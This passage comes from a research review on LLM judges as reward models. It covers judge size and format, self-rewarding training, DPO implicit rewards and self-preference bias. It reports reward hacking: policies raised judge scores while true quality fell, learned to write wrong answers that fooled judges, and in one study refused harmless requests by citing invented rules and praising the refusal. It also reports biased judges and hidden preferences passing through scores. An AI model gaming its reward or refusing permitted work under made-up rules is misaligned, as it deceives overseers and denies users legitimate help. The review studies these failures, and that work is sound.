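| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
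| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, an expected win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each setting had only one training run, and a second could have given different results.

A separate set of ratings, not comparable with those in the table, tracks the 4B policy trained with 4B judges in more detail. The policy's gold rating peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the rating from the reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating of the policy trained with it fell from 803 to 501. This reward hacking left the policy below one trained with an untuned reasoning judge, which had a gold rating of 542. Across all eight settings,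 the average drop from peak to the end of training was 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges.

Training a judge for longer could make it more accurate but less effective at training a policy. The researchers saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. Between steps 250 and 300, the judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the step-250 version trained the better policy.

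### Larger judges and larger policies

These were the best combinations in the study, ranked by the average of each policy's five highest gold ratings:

| Policy | Judge | Average of best five | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B, answer-only | 1,645 | 1,736 |
| 4B | 14B, answer-only | 1,630 | 1,719 |
| 4B | 8B, answer-only | 1,513 | 1,549 |
| 4B | 8B, reasoning | 1,488 | 1,507 |
| 4B | 4B, answer-only | 1,467 | 1,488 |
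| 4B | 14B, reasoning | 1,437 | 1,451 |

Judges larger than the policy still helped. Starting from a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, doubling the policy's size raised the rating about as much as making the judge 3.5 times larger. With reasoning judges, enlarging the judge helped more than enlarging the policy. An 8B policy with a 4B reasoning judge averaged 1,402, while a 4B policy with an 8B reasoning judge averaged 1,488.

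In a formula the team fitted to all 16 results, each doubling of the policy's size went with 176 more points and each doubling of the judge's size with 136 when the judges were answer-only. With reasoning judges, the figures were 119 and 116. The formula has six coefficients for 16 results, so it summarises this experiment and doesn't predict others.

### Was reasoning the problem?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the judges' output format, because the training method changed along with it. The answer-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning on the gold verdicts. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the right verdict but gave them no example reasoning to copy. The gold judge was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so it may have shared some biases with the answer-only judges.

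To check for this, the researchers asked a different judge, the 235B version of Qwen3, to compare the best stories from both kinds of training. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. The answer-only side won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. This neither confirms nor refutes the main result. A policy could also earn a high gold rating while writing repetitive stories. When a 4B policy was trained with a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

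Liu and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite result in March 2026. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and they trained Qwen3 judges on its scores. Every policy trained with judges that answered directly ended up with high rewards and poor gold scores, although larger judges delayed the decline. The gold scores kept rising for policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges.

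But those policies had also learned to fool the gold judge. A Llama 3.1 8B policy would refuse a harmless request, cite an invented rule that banned it, and add a note praising the refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this trick, but the judge still gave such answers high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public test of creative writing. The 8B policy scored 89.6% on that test, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

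Liu and colleagues' successful reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning. When the team skipped that stage and trained the judges only with reinforcement learning, as in the October study, policies exploited them just as they had exploited the direct judges. This helps to reconcile the two studies. In both, the judges that did best were those whose format and training most resembled the gold standard's. Each result may partly reflect that resemblance, and neither team had people rate the policies' answers.

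### One model as policy and judge

AI feedback was first used to train a separate reward model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model chose between two answers according to a written principle, and an ordinary reward model was trained on its choices. Yuan and colleagues removed that extra model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes their method as one where the policy rates its own answers one by one, and the ratings determine which answers form the preference pairs for its next round of training. The 2026 paper uses a simpler version as a baseline, in which a frozen copy of the starting policy answers "Yes" or "No" and each "Yes" earns a reward of 1.

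Training a model on its own verdicts can make it accept more of its answers without making more of them correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4B Qwen3 model solve school mathematics problems, judge its own solutions without seeing the correct answers, and train on its verdicts with DPO. The answer format discouraged reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not become inflated.

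If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can therefore never exceed the policy's error rate, 1 − a. It can reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 for one that is right 90% of the time. When Zhou let the policies reason first, their accuracy was 76–88% and the gap shrank to 9–13 points. So self-judging is most dangerous on tasks the policy often gets wrong, which are also where it most needs to improve.

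A judge from another family might be expected to catch these errors. Zhou tested this by showing the policy's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

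Llama was the hardest to fool, but every judge accepted more wrong answers than before. The policy had learned to write errors that look right to language models in general. Training against all three families at once didn't help. The policy learned to satisfy all of them, and a 14B judge outside the panel went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the same step made a 1.7B judge slightly worse. The method also requires a question with a definite answer, which rules out most of the open-ended requests for which developers use learned rewards.

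Another remedy is to give the evaluator a few correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, doing this for 1% of the prompts prevented the late collapse in accuracy that occurred when a model judged itself.

Sharing a model family with the policy doesn't by itself make a judge easier to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a 0.5B Qwen2.5 policy on school mathematics against frozen judges and measured how much of its initial ability to reject wrong answers each judge lost. The loss was 98% for a 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, 82% for a 3B one and 37% for a 7B one. The 7B Qwen judge lost less than judges of similar size from other families, which lost 67% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 85% (OLMo-2 7B). It was also the best of these three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, and that skill probably mattered more than its family.

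None of Wang's judges detectably improved the policies' accuracy on new problems. For the 0.5B policy, this may be weak evidence about the judges, since rewarding correct answers didn't clearly improve accuracy either. Rewarding correct answers did raise a 1.5B policy's accuracy by about five points.

### DPO's implicit reward

DPO uses the policy as its own reward model, but the policy doesn't write a verdict. The implicit reward is a constant times the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, so an answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. Huang and colleagues found these scores less accurate than those of ordinary reward models, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports the same for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

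Razin and colleagues traced the weakness to sensitivity to wording. They trained scalar and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, where the preferred answer always agreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the scalar models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

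Raising the probability of "Yes" at the start of an answer lowers the probability of alternatives such as "Certainly", so an answer that means the same thing can lose implicit reward. A scalar head computes its score from the hidden state, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings, so what it learns about one answer carries over to the other.

Although the implicit reward does worse than a scalar head on some tests, it did as well or better on mathematics and code after training on general chat. Razin and colleagues also rejected the explanation that implicit reward models fall behind because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a puzzle about finding a route through a network, a 1B Pythia model picked the valid route from a pair 99.3% of the time but never wrote one itself.

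An accurate implicit reward does not reliably indicate a good policy. In 2024 experiments on overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues found that, among policies of the same size, there was no visible relationship between the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward and how often GPT-4 preferred that policy's summaries.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

Many judges rate their own answers too highly, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether answers met requirements that a program could also check. They compared how often each judge passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models. On programming problems, most judges were significantly more lenient with their own failures. The ratio of the two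 pass rates was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the effect was significant for only two judges.

GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so its ratio compares two small numbers and is less alarming than it looks. The ratio also needn't mean that GPT-5 favors its own style. If GPT-5 writes a program with a bug, it probably failed to detect the bug while writing and may miss it again when judging. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias without removing it. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly.

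Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate a judge's favouritism towards its own answers from poor judgement. They took questions that the judge had answered badly and had it compare its own answer with a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model, and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average 39% probability of being better, but only 7 percentage points of this was self-preference. For Gemma 2 9B, self-preference accounted for 23 of the 44 points.

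A more capable model isn't necessarily a fairer judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by having them choose between answers of nearly equal quality. Several of the strongest models could reliably tell good answers from bad ones but still clearly favoured their own. Having the models judge several qualities separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

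Hiding who wrote an answer does little to stop a judge from favoring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, although one would expect the bias to increase.

Most of these tests compare answers from different models, but in on-policy training the judge usually scores only the policy's answers. A general preference for one model's writing therefore raises all the scores and has little effect. This preference matters more when the pairs mix several models' answers, as in the Tulu 3 data that GPT-4o labelled. In on-policy training, the judge's blind spots are a greater danger than this preference, because the policy can be rewarded for mistakes the judge misses.

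A judge built from the same model as the policy can also pass on traits unrelated to quality. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden preferences, such as for one animal over another, can reach a policy through the judge's scores. On the paper's scale, the average transfer was 0.041 when the judge came from the policy's own model, −0.007 with an 8B judge from the same family, and 0.012 with one from another family. Using a different model as the judge, even one from the same family, therefore removed most of the effect.
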